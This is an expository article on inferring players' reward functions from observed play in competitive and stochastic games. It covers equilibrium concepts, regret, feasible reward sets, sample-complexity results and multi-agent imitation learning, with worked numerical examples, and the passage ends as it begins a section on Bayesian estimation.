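# Inferring reward functions from play in competitive games

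## Games, equilibria and the problem of inferring rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In its competitive form, an observer records what two or more players do in each situation and tries to work out what each was trying to achieve. The observer knows which moves are open to each player and how those moves change the situation, but not the rewards. Game theorists usually work on the forward problem, which is to compute the play that rational players would settle on given known rewards. The inverse problem is to find rewards that could have produced the observed play.

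Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, define an inverse game as a game without its payoff functions, together with the strategies an observer saw. A solution is any set of payoff functions under which those strategies form an equilibrium, roughly a state of play that no player has reason to leave. Studies differ in how much the observer sees. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, assume the observer knows the players' complete policies, meaning the exact probability of every action in every state. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, assume the observer sees only a sample of actions and must estimate the probabilities from it.

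Recovered rewards are useful for prediction because a reward function remains useful when the player's situation changes mildly, as Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They can also be used to analyze markets. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose auditing pricing algorithms by inferring the profit priorities behind their responses to competitors. Another use is in computer security, where attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

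### Stochastic games, policies and values

The usual model is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It has a set of states and, for each player $i$, a set of actions. In a simple football game on a grid, for instance, the state is the players' positions and who has the ball. In every round the players see the current state $s$ and choose their actions at the same time, which form the joint action $a$. Player $i$ then receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$, and the game moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, so both the reward and the next state depend on every player's action.

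If the players' rewards always add to zero, the game is zero-sum. With two players this means $r_2=-r_1$, so a single function describes what both of them want. A general-sum game has no such restriction. A game with one state and one round reduces to a table of payoffs, and a player's rule for choosing in it is a strategy. Over many states the corresponding rule is a policy,

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s),$$

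the probability that player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ in state $s$. Write $\pi$ for all the players' policies together and $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone's except player $i$'s.

The value function measures how well a player does in the long run:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_i(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big).$$

This is the total reward that player $i$ can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1; at 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. A companion quantity, the Q-function, gives the value of one particular joint action now, followed by the usual policies:

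$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i^{\pi}(s').$$

For fixed policies, the value is a linear function of the rewards. Lin and colleagues write it as $V_\pi=(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi r$, where $B_\pi$ averages the rewards over the players' action probabilities and $G_\pi$ holds the resulting probabilities of moving from state to state. So once the observer knows the policies, any statement that a player could not have done better by switching to a given policy is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The forward problem lacks this linearity because its unknowns are the policies, which multiply one another.

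### Best responses, regret and equilibrium

A best response is the policy that earns a player most, given what the others do:

$$\pi_i^{\mathrm{BR}}\in\arg\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Regret is the distance between that best result and the actual one,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_i(\pi;s)=\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s),$$

or how much player $i$ could have gained by acting differently while the others acted as they did. It is never negative.

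In a Nash equilibrium every player's regret is zero. No player gains by deviating alone:

$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s)\ \ge\ V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi^*_{-i})}(s)\quad\text{for every player } i,\ \text{state } s\ \text{and policy } \pi_i.$$

Regret can also measure how far play is from equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the largest regret of any player, while Goktas and colleagues use the sum of all players' regrets, which they call exploitability.

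Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently of one another. Correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, drops that requirement. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from a distribution $\sigma$ and tells each player only that player's own part of it. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018), in *Computational Rationalization*, offer the traffic light as an everyday case. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from the instruction:

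$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big(u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all } i,\,a_i,\,a_i'.$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. In a stochastic game, the Q-function at each state replaces it. The sum runs only over the other players' actions because a player who hears their own instruction learns something about the instructions the others received.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but the game of chicken shows that the converse fails. Two drivers each dare or give way. If both dare, they crash and each gets 0. If both give way, each gets 6. Otherwise the one who dares gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose the mediator picks each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability one third. A driver told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to dare or give way, so obeying yields 4 on average and daring yields 3.5. A driver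 told to dare gets 7 by obeying and 6 by giving way. Neither has a reason to disobey, yet no pair of independent strategies could produce this pattern, because drivers who each dare some of the time would sometimes crash.

### A running example

The table lists the row player's payoffs in a zero-sum game, played once, in which each player has two actions. The column player receives the negatives of these payoffs.

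| | Column's first action | Column's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row's first action | 2 | −1 |
| Row's second action | −1 | 1 |

Either player does worse by being predictable. If the row player always chose the first action, the column player would answer with the second, and the row player would lose 1 every time. Always choosing the second action is no better. If the row player instead chooses the first action with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ against the column player's first action and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ against the second. The column player will choose the action that gives the row player the smaller payoff. Since the first payoff rises with $p$ and the second falls, the row player's best guarantee is where the two are equal. Solving $3p-1=1-2p$ gives $p=0.4$ and a payoff of 0.2.

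The column player's calculation is the same, because the table is symmetric. If the column player uses the first action with probability $q$, the row player's expected payoff is $3q-1$ from one row and $1-2q$ from the other. The column player minimizes the larger of these by choosing $q=0.4$, where both equal 0.2. Each player therefore uses the first action with probability 0.4, and the value of the game to the row player is 0.2.

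For any payoff table $A$, with strategies written as vectors $p$ and $q$, the general definition is

$$\mathrm{value}(A)=\max_{p}\min_{q}\,p^{\top}Aq.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, minimax strategies give each player the best result they can guarantee, and together they form a Nash equilibrium. The pair $(p, q)$ is minimax, with value $V$, exactly when every entry of $A^{\top}p$ is at least $V$ and every entry of $Aq$ is at most $V$. In the example, both products equal $(0.2,\,0.2)$. An observer who knows $p$ and $q$ but not $A$ can use this test to check candidate payoff tables. Lloyd Shapley extended the idea to stochastic games in 1953 by showing that minimax policies exist for which $V_\pi(s)=\mathrm{value}(Q_\pi(s))$ in every state. Each state can then be treated as a table game whose payoffs include the value of future play.

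In such equilibria, a player's mistake can create regret for the opponent instead of the player, so an observer who looked only at the player's own possible gains would miss it. Suppose the row player drifts to an even split while the column player stays at 0.4. The row player has no regret, since both rows still earn 0.2 against that opponent. The column player has regret, because always choosing the second action would hold the row player to 0 instead of 0.2.

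### Inverse learning with a single player

The inverse problem is older than its application to games. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces it to Kalman, who in 1964 started from a control law for a dynamical system and looked for the functions that the law optimises. Stuart Russell posed the problem for learning agents in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presented methods for solving it.

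Ng and Russell worked with a Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with one player. Suppose the reward $R$ depends only on the state. Let $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and $P_a$ the same probabilities if the player always took action $a$. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

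Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out the derivation for students. An optimal action has the highest Q-value. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the player takes, so it cancels when Q-values are compared. The player's usual action must therefore lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any alternative would lead to.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, and so do many others. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They add up the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one over all states, then subtract a penalty proportional to $\|R\|_1$, the summed size of the rewards. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) explains that this penalty favours small and simple answers. The result is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

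An observer could apply all this to a game, one player at a time, by counting the opponent as part of the environment. The reward that comes out is then an average over the opponent's policy. In the notation of Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, it is

$$r_{\pi^2}(s,a^1)=\sum_{a^2}r(s,a^1,a^2)\,\pi^2(a^2\mid s).$$

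In the running example, the average is 0.2 for both of the row player's actions. They look equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal, and the single-player account cannot explain why the row player chose the first action 40% of the time. The column player's incentives explain this, but the averaging has removed them.

The errors get worse when the payoffs change. If the payoff in the top left corner rises from 2 to 5, an observer who holds the column player fixed at 0.4 adds $0.4\times 3=1.2$ to the average for the first action. That gives 1.4, against 0.2 for the second action, so the observer predicts that the row player will now choose the first action every time. But the column player also responds to the change, and solving the game again gives a probability of 0.25 for each player's first action and a value of 0.5. The row player uses the first action less often than before, even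 though its payoff has risen, because the column player has become warier of it. A row player who followed the single-player prediction would meet the column player's second action and lose 1.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) replaces optimality with equilibrium because each player's best policy depends on the policies of the others. If the opponent's policy stays the same, the reward averaged over the opponent's actions is good enough for predicting the player's choices, and the single-player approach loses little.

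Lin and colleagues compared the single-player and multi-player methods on simulated football. Two players moved on a four-by-five grid, with 800 possible states, and followed minimax policies that the observer knew in full. Each method had to recover one player's rewards and so locate the goal squares. The multi-player method's rewards were much closer to the true ones. In a harder version, where players could also shoot from a distance, the single-player method gave no reasonable estimate of the chance of scoring from each square. The comparison favours the multi-player method, because the simulation was built to satisfy that method's central assumption, but both methods were given the same policies and the same kind of prior guess about the rewards.

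### Three choices

Methods for inferring rewards in games replace the optimal policy of the single-player theory with an equilibrium. The designer of such a method must choose an equilibrium concept, a measure of how well the equilibrium fits the observed play, and a rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well.

*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) calls the first of these a central challenge. It studies traffic, where drivers coordinate in ways that Nash equilibrium doesn't allow because it assumes independent choices, and one of its two methods uses correlated equilibrium instead. Minimax policies suit two-player zero-sum games, and quantal response equilibrium allows for players who make mistakes. The choice also depends on how much computation is needed, because a Nash equilibrium can be very hard to find outside two-player zero-sum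 games.

For the second choice, a natural candidate is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed play. If $\pi^{r}$ is the equilibrium under rewards $r$, the likelihood of a record of states and actions is

$$L(r)=\prod_t\prod_i\pi_i^{r}(a_{i,t}\mid s_t),$$

leaving out the chances of moving between states, which do not depend on $r$ when the rules are known. Other measures compare strategies directly. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, set three side by side: the squared distance from the observed play to the nearest equilibrium, the sum of the players' regrets, and the degree to which the play violates the first-order conditions for equilibrium. Take the row player who drifted to an even split. The squared distance is 0.02 and the summed regret is 0.2; the third measure equals the second whenever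 payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy, as they are here. The practical difference is in the work required. To measure the distance, one has to solve the forward problem for every candidate reward, whereas regret calls only for each player's best response to what the others did.

However, regret can be lowered just by shrinking the payoffs. Halving them all halves it, and setting them to zero eliminates it. Feik and colleagues prevent this by requiring the unknown weights in the payoff functions to be non-negative and to add to one. Some such rule is always necessary because many different rewards are consistent with the same play, and which rule to use is the third choice. A designer can restrict the payoffs to a family with few parameters, or start from a prior belief about them and take the most probable candidate. Barbara and colleagues prefer to estimate the whole set of payoffs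 that fit and let users select from it, because an auction designer and a security analyst may want different ones.

| Method | Equilibrium notion | Measure of fit | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Minimax policies | Play must satisfy the equilibrium inequalities exactly | Most probable reward under a Gaussian prior |
| Waugh and colleagues | Correlated equilibrium | Predicted play has no more regret than observed play, whatever the payoff weights | Maximum entropy, applied to the predicted play |
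| Liao and colleagues | Quantal response equilibrium | Squared error in the equilibrium equations | Single estimate if the data fix one, otherwise a set |
| Feik and colleagues | Nash equilibrium | Sum of regrets | Weights non-negative and adding to one |
| Barbara and colleagues | Exact or approximate Nash equilibrium | Estimated strategies satisfy the equilibrium inequalities | None; the whole set is the answer |

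Some recent work relaxes the first choice. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, does not require the play to be in equilibrium. The method takes a belief as an input, and equilibrium is only one possible source of that belief. The third choice remains, because the method returns one representative set of rewards, which is not necessarily the true one.

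## What observed play can and cannot reveal about rewards

### The feasible reward set

As explained above, the conditions for equilibrium are linear in the unknown rewards once an observer knows the players' strategies. For a two-player zero-sum game played once, with payoff table $A$ and strategies $p$ and $q$, they are

$$(Aq)_i\ \le\ p^{\top}Aq\ \text{ for every row } i,\qquad (A^{\top}p)_j\ \ge\ p^{\top}Aq\ \text{ for every column } j.$$

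In a game over many states, it is enough to check that no player gains by switching to one other action in one state:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i,a_{-i})\ \le\ V_i^{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for every player } i,\ \text{state } s\ \text{and action } a_i.$$

The feasible reward set consists of all reward functions under which the observed play is an equilibrium.

As in the single-player problem, this set contains the all-zero reward whatever the players did, because both sides of every inequality are then zero. Under that reward, players have no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. The same is true of any reward that is constant everywhere. More data cannot rule out these rewards, so an observer can exclude them only by assumption.

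### Two equations for four payoffs

In the running example, both players choose their first action with probability 0.4. Call the unknown payoffs $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row. A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must find them equally good, since otherwise the player would use only the better one. The inequalities therefore become equations:

$$0.4a+0.6b=0.4c+0.6d,\qquad 0.4a+0.6c=0.4b+0.6d.$$

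Subtracting the second from the first gives $b=c$, and then $d=(2a+b)/3$. Two of the four payoffs remain free, and every solution has the form

$$k\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}+m\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The number $m$ shifts every payoff by the same amount, and a positive $k$ only changes the units, so neither affects what the players want. A negative $k$ reverses what they want. With $k=-1$ and $m=0$, the payoffs are −2 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The row player now wants the two choices to differ and the column player wants them to match, the opposite of the original game. Yet each player still chooses the first action 40% of the time, so an observer cannot tell which player is trying to match the other, however many rounds they watch.

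This reversal works in any zero-sum game in which both players use all their actions, because the equilibrium conditions are then equations, which still hold when both sides change sign. Unused actions add inequalities, which may not hold after the reversal, so they give the observer some information. Suppose the row player also has a third action that always has a payoff of −3, and never uses it. Reversing the whole table would raise that payoff to 3, and the row player would switch to the third action. But if the observer reverses only the first two rows and leaves the third at −3, the play is still an equilibrium. The observer can therefore infer that the third action is bad for the row player, but not which outcomes the row player prefers in the other two rows.

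With more actions the ambiguity grows. Let each player have $M$ actions and use all of them. Every entry of $Aq$ must equal the value of the game $V$, and so must every entry of $A^{\top}p$. That makes $2M$ equations in $M^2+1$ unknowns, counting $V$. One equation is redundant, because both groups imply $p^{\top}Aq=V$. The number of free dimensions is therefore

$$M^2+1-(2M-1)=M^2-2M+2.$$

This number is 2 for two actions, 5 for three, and 82 for ten, where the table has 100 entries. In the two-action game, observed play determines the payoffs except for shifting, rescaling or reversing them. With three actions, quite different games can produce the same play. If both players choose each action a third of the time, they may be playing rock-paper-scissors, or a game in which the row player wins 1 by matching the column player's choice and gets nothing otherwise.

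Without the zero-sum restriction, the observer can infer even less. Each player has a separate table of $M^2$ payoffs, but that player's indifference between actions gives only $M-1$ equations. In two-action games, this leaves six of the players' eight payoffs free. Choosing one candidate therefore requires a selection rule, such as a Gaussian prior.

### Estimating the set from a sample

Barbara and colleagues work out how many rounds an observer who sees only actions needs to estimate the feasible set. In their setting, two players with $M$ actions each repeat a game whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and draw their actions independently from fixed strategies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the observer must return a set of payoff tables whose Hausdorff distance from the true feasible set is below $\varepsilon$. This means that every feasible table has a match in the estimate that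 differs from it by less than $\varepsilon$ in every entry, and every table in the estimate has such a match in the feasible set.

If players are in exact equilibrium, a finite record of their play is not enough to estimate the feasible set, the rewards consistent with their strategies, without a further assumption. Suppose the column player always uses the first action, and the row player has used the second in every recorded round. If the row player never uses the first action, the observer can conclude only that its payoff is no higher than the second's. But if the row player uses it once in a million rounds, the two payoffs must be exactly equal. A record of ordinary length looks the same in both cases, but the feasible sets are far apart. For example, payoffs of −1 for the first action and 1 for the second belong to the first set but are far from anything in the second.

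Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that every action a player uses at all has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. The number of rounds needed is then of the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-p_{\min})\big)}+\frac{M+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

The first term is the time it takes to find out which actions are in use. An action with a probability of 1% has a 5% chance of staying unseen for 298 rounds. The second term is the time it takes to estimate the probabilities well enough, and it quadruples when $\varepsilon$ halves.

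If the players are only close to equilibrium, with no player's regret above $\alpha$, the assumption about rare actions becomes unnecessary. The order is now

$$\frac{M+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^{2}},$$

provided $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $1/\sqrt{M}$. The tolerance $\alpha$ smooths over the jump in the previous example. A row player who uses an inferior action with probability $x$ loses $x$ times the payoff gap, so the gap can be as large as $\alpha/x$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $x=0.05$ that limit is 4. No gap can exceed 2 on this payoff scale, so the rare action hardly restricts the payoffs, and it matters little whether the observer has noticed it.

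The limit starts to matter when $x$ reaches $\alpha/2$. From there the set of feasible payoffs shrinks in proportion as $x$ grows, so the observer must estimate a small probability with a small relative error. Estimating a probability of $\alpha/2$ to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, which explains the $\alpha$ in the denominator. An observer who allows the players a regret of 0.01 needs about a hundred times as many rounds as the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term alone would give.

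Both rates hold for zero-sum and general-sum games, and a simple procedure achieves them. The observer counts how often each player used each action, treats the frequencies as the true strategies, and returns every table for which they form an equilibrium or an $\alpha$-approximate one. In the worst case, no other method needs substantially fewer rounds. More data make the estimate of the feasible set more accurate but don't shrink the set itself. Even a perfect estimate for a ten-action zero-sum game in exact equilibrium has 82 free dimensions if the players use all their actions.

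### Equilibria that nobody played

Freihaut and Ramponi study feasible rewards in general-sum stochastic games, where a game can have several equilibria and the observer sees only one. They worry mainly about what happens when someone uses the recovered rewards to compute new policies.

In a game with two players and two actions, suppose each player earns 3 if both choose the first action, 2 if only that player does, 1 if only the other player does, and 0 if neither does. The first action is better whatever the other player does, so both always choose it. From this the observer learns that a player does not gain by being the only one to switch. The observer never sees what happens when the other player chooses the second action, so the play reveals nothing about those payoffs. If the observer replaced the 0 with a 4, the observed play would still be an equilibrium, but both players choosing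 the second action would be a more profitable one. Players who trusted the recovered payoffs might well choose it. In the real game they would earn 0, and either of them could gain 2 by switching. If the game were repeated forever with a discount factor of 0.9, each player's regret would be 20.

Freihaut and Ramponi prove that such failures can be as bad as possible. For any method that picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set, there is a game in which an equilibrium under the recovered reward has regret of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ under the true one, even though the observer knows the observed equilibrium exactly. In their stag hunt experiment, where two hunters do best by cooperating but each can get a smaller payoff alone, the recovered rewards created extra equilibria of this kind.

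One response is to require the rewards to fit every equilibrium of the true game. This makes the feasible set more informative, but observers seldom see all the equilibria, and computing even one can be intractable in a general-sum game. Freihaut and Ramponi instead study players who receive a bonus for randomising, measured by the entropy of their policies. If the bonus is large enough, the equilibrium is unique and the players use every action. In small test games, rewards recovered from such play correlated better with the true rewards and created no new equilibria in which players do not randomise.

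For two players with action sets $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ and state set $\mathcal S$, they show that the number of samples needed for a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ (here counting the entropy bonus) is of the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A||\mathcal B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the rewards and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any action. If the rarest action becomes half as likely, the requirement grows sixteenfold. The result also assumes that the observer can sample any state and any joint action at will, which someone who merely watches a game can't do.

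Even this richer play does not determine the reward of each joint action. A player's policy supplies one condition for each state and each of that player's actions, $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ in all, but the reward function has $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A||\mathcal B|$ entries. The observer can recover only the average reward over the opponent's actions, and needs to see play against two different opponents to do so. However, if a player's reward is the sum of a part that depends on that player's own action and a part that depends on the opponent's, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant from suitable observations in two environments.

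### The states that nobody visits

In a game with many states, equilibrium play also depends on what would happen after moves that the players never make. We can add a stage to the running example in which the column player first chooses whether to end the game at 0 or go on to the payoff table, where the row player can guarantee 0.2. Against a competent row player, the column player ends the game every time, so the record contains no play of the table.

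Suppose a learner studies the record and then replaces the row player. It can copy all the observed play, but it has to guess how to play the table because the column player never entered. If it chooses the first action 80% of the time, the column player can enter, answer with the second action and win 0.6 on average. An observer trying to infer rewards can conclude from the column player's refusal to enter only that the table's value to the row player is at least 0, which is true of countless tables.

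*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that coincide when there is only one player. A mediator, such as a route-planning app, learns from records how to recommend actions to a group. The value gap is the most that any player loses under the learned recommendations compared with the original ones, if everybody obeys. The regret gap is how much more a player could gain by disobeying the learned recommendations than by disobeying the original ones. The paper constructs a game in which the learner reproduces the frequency of every state and joint action exactly, so the value gap is zero whatever the rewards, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds $H$. This happens because one player can deviate into a state that the original recommendations never reach, and the learner does not know what the original mediator would have recommended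 there.

If the recorded play spends at least a fraction $\beta$ of its time in every state, there is a guarantee. Let $e$ be the average error in copying and let $u$ bound how much a single step can change a player's prospects under the original recommendations. The regret gap is then at most of order

$$\frac{e\,u\,H}{\beta},$$

and Tang and colleagues show that this is tight for plain copying. Since $\beta$ can shrink exponentially as games get longer, the guarantee is often weak. It is equally tight for a multi-player form of inverse reinforcement learning that practises in the environment until its play matches the record. Practice of this sort removes a factor of $H$ from the value gap, but it cannot supply the missing recommendations. Two further algorithms get rid of the $1/\beta$. MALICE still needs the record to cover every state but gives more weight to the states that deviations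 would reach, while BLADES asks the original mediator what to do in those states.

These results concern how errors add up. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, count how much data a learner needs, mainly in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose it sees $N$ recorded games and copies the frequency of each action in each state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the two players' summed regret is at most

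$$C\cdot\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|\,A_{\max}\log^2(2|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the larger number of actions. The coefficient $C$ describes coverage. To find it, let one player exploit the copied policy of the other, and let that exploiting policy meet the original opponent. $C$ is large if this leads to states that are rare in the record, and infinite if it leads to states that are absent.

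Freihaut and colleagues show that no method that learns from a fixed record of play can be sure of success when even best responses to the original players can lead to states missing from the record. For every such method, there is a zero-sum game of this kind in which its expected regret is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. This holds even with unlimited data and complete knowledge of how actions move the game between states.

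That left open the case in which only a foolish deviation leads to an unrecorded state. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) settles it with a three-state game much like the extended example above. Entering the third state is a mistake against the original row player, so nobody has a reason to go there in the original equilibrium, but it can be an excellent move against a learner that has never seen the state. The relevant quantity is therefore $C_{\max}$, the worst coverage over all policies the learner might end up with. Any method that uses a fixed record needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ observations to bring the regret down to $\varepsilon$. Plain copying needs about $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, so no other such method can improve on its dependence on $\varepsilon$.

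This limit does not apply to a learner that can ask the original players what they would do in a given state. The table shows how the number of observations needed grows as the target $\varepsilon$ shrinks, omitting factors that depend on the size of the game.

| Method | Access to the original players | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Fixed record | $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any method | Fixed record | At least $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ |
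| MAIL-BRO | Questions, plus a routine that computes best responses | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| MURMAIL | Questions | $1/\varepsilon^8$ |
| MAIL-WARM | Questions | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

MURMAIL repeatedly trains an opponent to steer the game towards states where the learner and the original player disagree most, and queries the original player there. MAIL-WARM first learns to reach each state in turn, without any rewards from the game, and then collects the player's answers along the way. For a target of 0.1, the two differ by a factor of a million, not counting the factors for game size.

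The lower bounds apply to any procedure that turns a record into policies, including one that infers rewards first and then solves the game. But they are worst-case results, and in the games that produce the worst case, the unrecorded states bear no relation to the recorded ones. If an observer has good reason to think that rewards depend on a few features, such as the distance to a goal, recorded states can provide evidence about the unrecorded ones.

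Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, make this idea precise for games in which each player's rewards and transitions, averaged over the original opponent's play, are linear in known features. Coverage is then measured over features, with a coefficient that never exceeds $C_{\max}$ and can be finite when $C_{\max}$ is infinite. The features must also fit the game. Giving every state and action the same features would make coverage perfect, but those features could not describe any interesting game. For learners that can make queries, they also give an algorithm that needs an amount of data that depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. A neural-network version clearly outperformed plain copying at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

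The structure of the game can also help. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that reproducing the frequency of every state and action recovers the equilibrium if the original play visits every state. It also gives a bound for players with dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do. If $n$ players use such strategies and the learner copies them with error $e$, the learner's regret is at most $2ne/(1-\gamma)^2$. For two players, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 4, where the worst possible regret is 20. Dominant strategies are rare in competitive games, and the running example has none. There, any mixture is a best response for the row player when the column player is at 0.4, but only the first action is when the column player drifts to 0.41. The regret from ignoring that drift is only 0.03, but a bound that depends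 on how far best responses move becomes useless.

### Observing the same players in varied company

Observing a player against different opponents removes some of this ambiguity. Suppose the row player of the running example meets a new opponent who chooses the first action 80% of the time. Under the true payoffs, the row player earns 1.4 on average from the first action and −0.6 from the second, and will choose the first. Under the reversed payoffs, the second action would be better. A single round is therefore enough to show whether the row player wants to match, provided the row player knows the opponent's habits, responds well to them and wants the same things as before.

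Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use varied company to separate what players want for themselves from how they feel about others. They suppose that player $i$ in a group of $n$ acts on the reward

$$R_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the player's own reward, which depends on the state and that player's action, and $\lambda_i$ is the player's level of altruism. A selfish player has $\lambda_i=0$ and a spiteful one has a negative $\lambda_i$. The game is zero-sum if $\lambda_i=-1$ for every player, and all players share the same goal if $\lambda_i=n-1$ for every player. The model assumes that players know one another's rewards and that their altruism does not depend on whom they meet.

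In a single group, different combinations of own rewards and altruism can explain the same play. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that two groups per player are enough to separate them, if the players follow a noisy equilibrium and the groups differ sufficiently. To state the condition, let $T_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states when the player chooses action $a$ in one group, and let $T'_a$ hold those in the other. The rows

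$$\big(\,I-\gamma T_a\ \ \ I-\gamma T'_a\,\big)\quad\text{for all actions } a,$$

stacked on top of one another, must have rank $2|\mathcal S|-1$, the highest possible. The player's companions must therefore behave differently enough in the two groups to change where each action leads. If this holds for every player, the altruism levels follow exactly and the own rewards up to a constant. It does not take many people: for a two-player game, three players who meet in all three pairings will do.

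In this model, a player's present action doesn't affect what the others earn in the same round, because their rewards depend on their own actions. Altruism therefore shows only in how the player steers the game towards states that are better or worse for the others. An observer who sees the player in one group could mistake this steering for a selfish preference, but the same preference would also have to explain how the player behaves in other groups. This argument requires the others' rewards to vary between states, so in a game with only one state, altruism of this kind would not affect the player's behaviour.

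Villin and Dimitrakakis test the idea on random three-player games with 512 states and five actions. They compare four groupings of four players with a single group, using the same total amount of data. Their preferred method first estimates the policies, then favours rewards under which each policy is close to a noisy best response. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error in estimating altruism fell from 0.352 with one group to 0.024 with four. A second method, which solves for an equilibrium under each candidate reward, was already accurate with one group and improved only from 0.059 to 0.040. The benefit of observing several groups therefore depended heavily on the method.

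They also simulate a kitchen in which two of three cooks work each shift. One cook wants to deliver meals, another wants to cook them, and the third wants to do both. All three are selfish or mildly spiteful. The task is to infer their rewards and then build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. The error measures how far a cook's results with this partner differed from those with a partner that knew the true rewards. It was 0.025 when the method saw all three pairings and 0.330 when it saw only one. MAMQL, an existing method that also saw only one pairing, had an error of 0.450. When MAMQL's partner was meant to be more altruistic, the cook did no better and sometimes did worse, because MAMQL had mixed up the cooks' own goals with their attitudes to each other.

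The players in both experiments were simulated and followed the kind of noisy equilibrium that the theorem assumes. Real people may know less than these players about what their companions want, and may be kinder to some companions than to others. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice, and that an observer cannot freely choose companions who would satisfy it. The method works partly because the players are noisy, since players who sometimes make mistakes try more of their actions. Liao and colleagues likewise find that when noisy strategies explore too little, some directions in the space of possible payoffs stay undetermined.

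## Minimax likelihoods and Bayesian estimation in zero-sum games

Because so many rewards fit the same play, an observer who wants a single answer has to bring in other information. Lin and colleagues do this with Bayesian statistics. The observer first writes down a prior, a probability distribution $f(r)$ that describes their beliefs about the rewards before they saw any play. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood of the observed policies $\pi$:

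$$f(r\mid\pi)\ \propto\ p(\pi\mid r)\,f(r).$$

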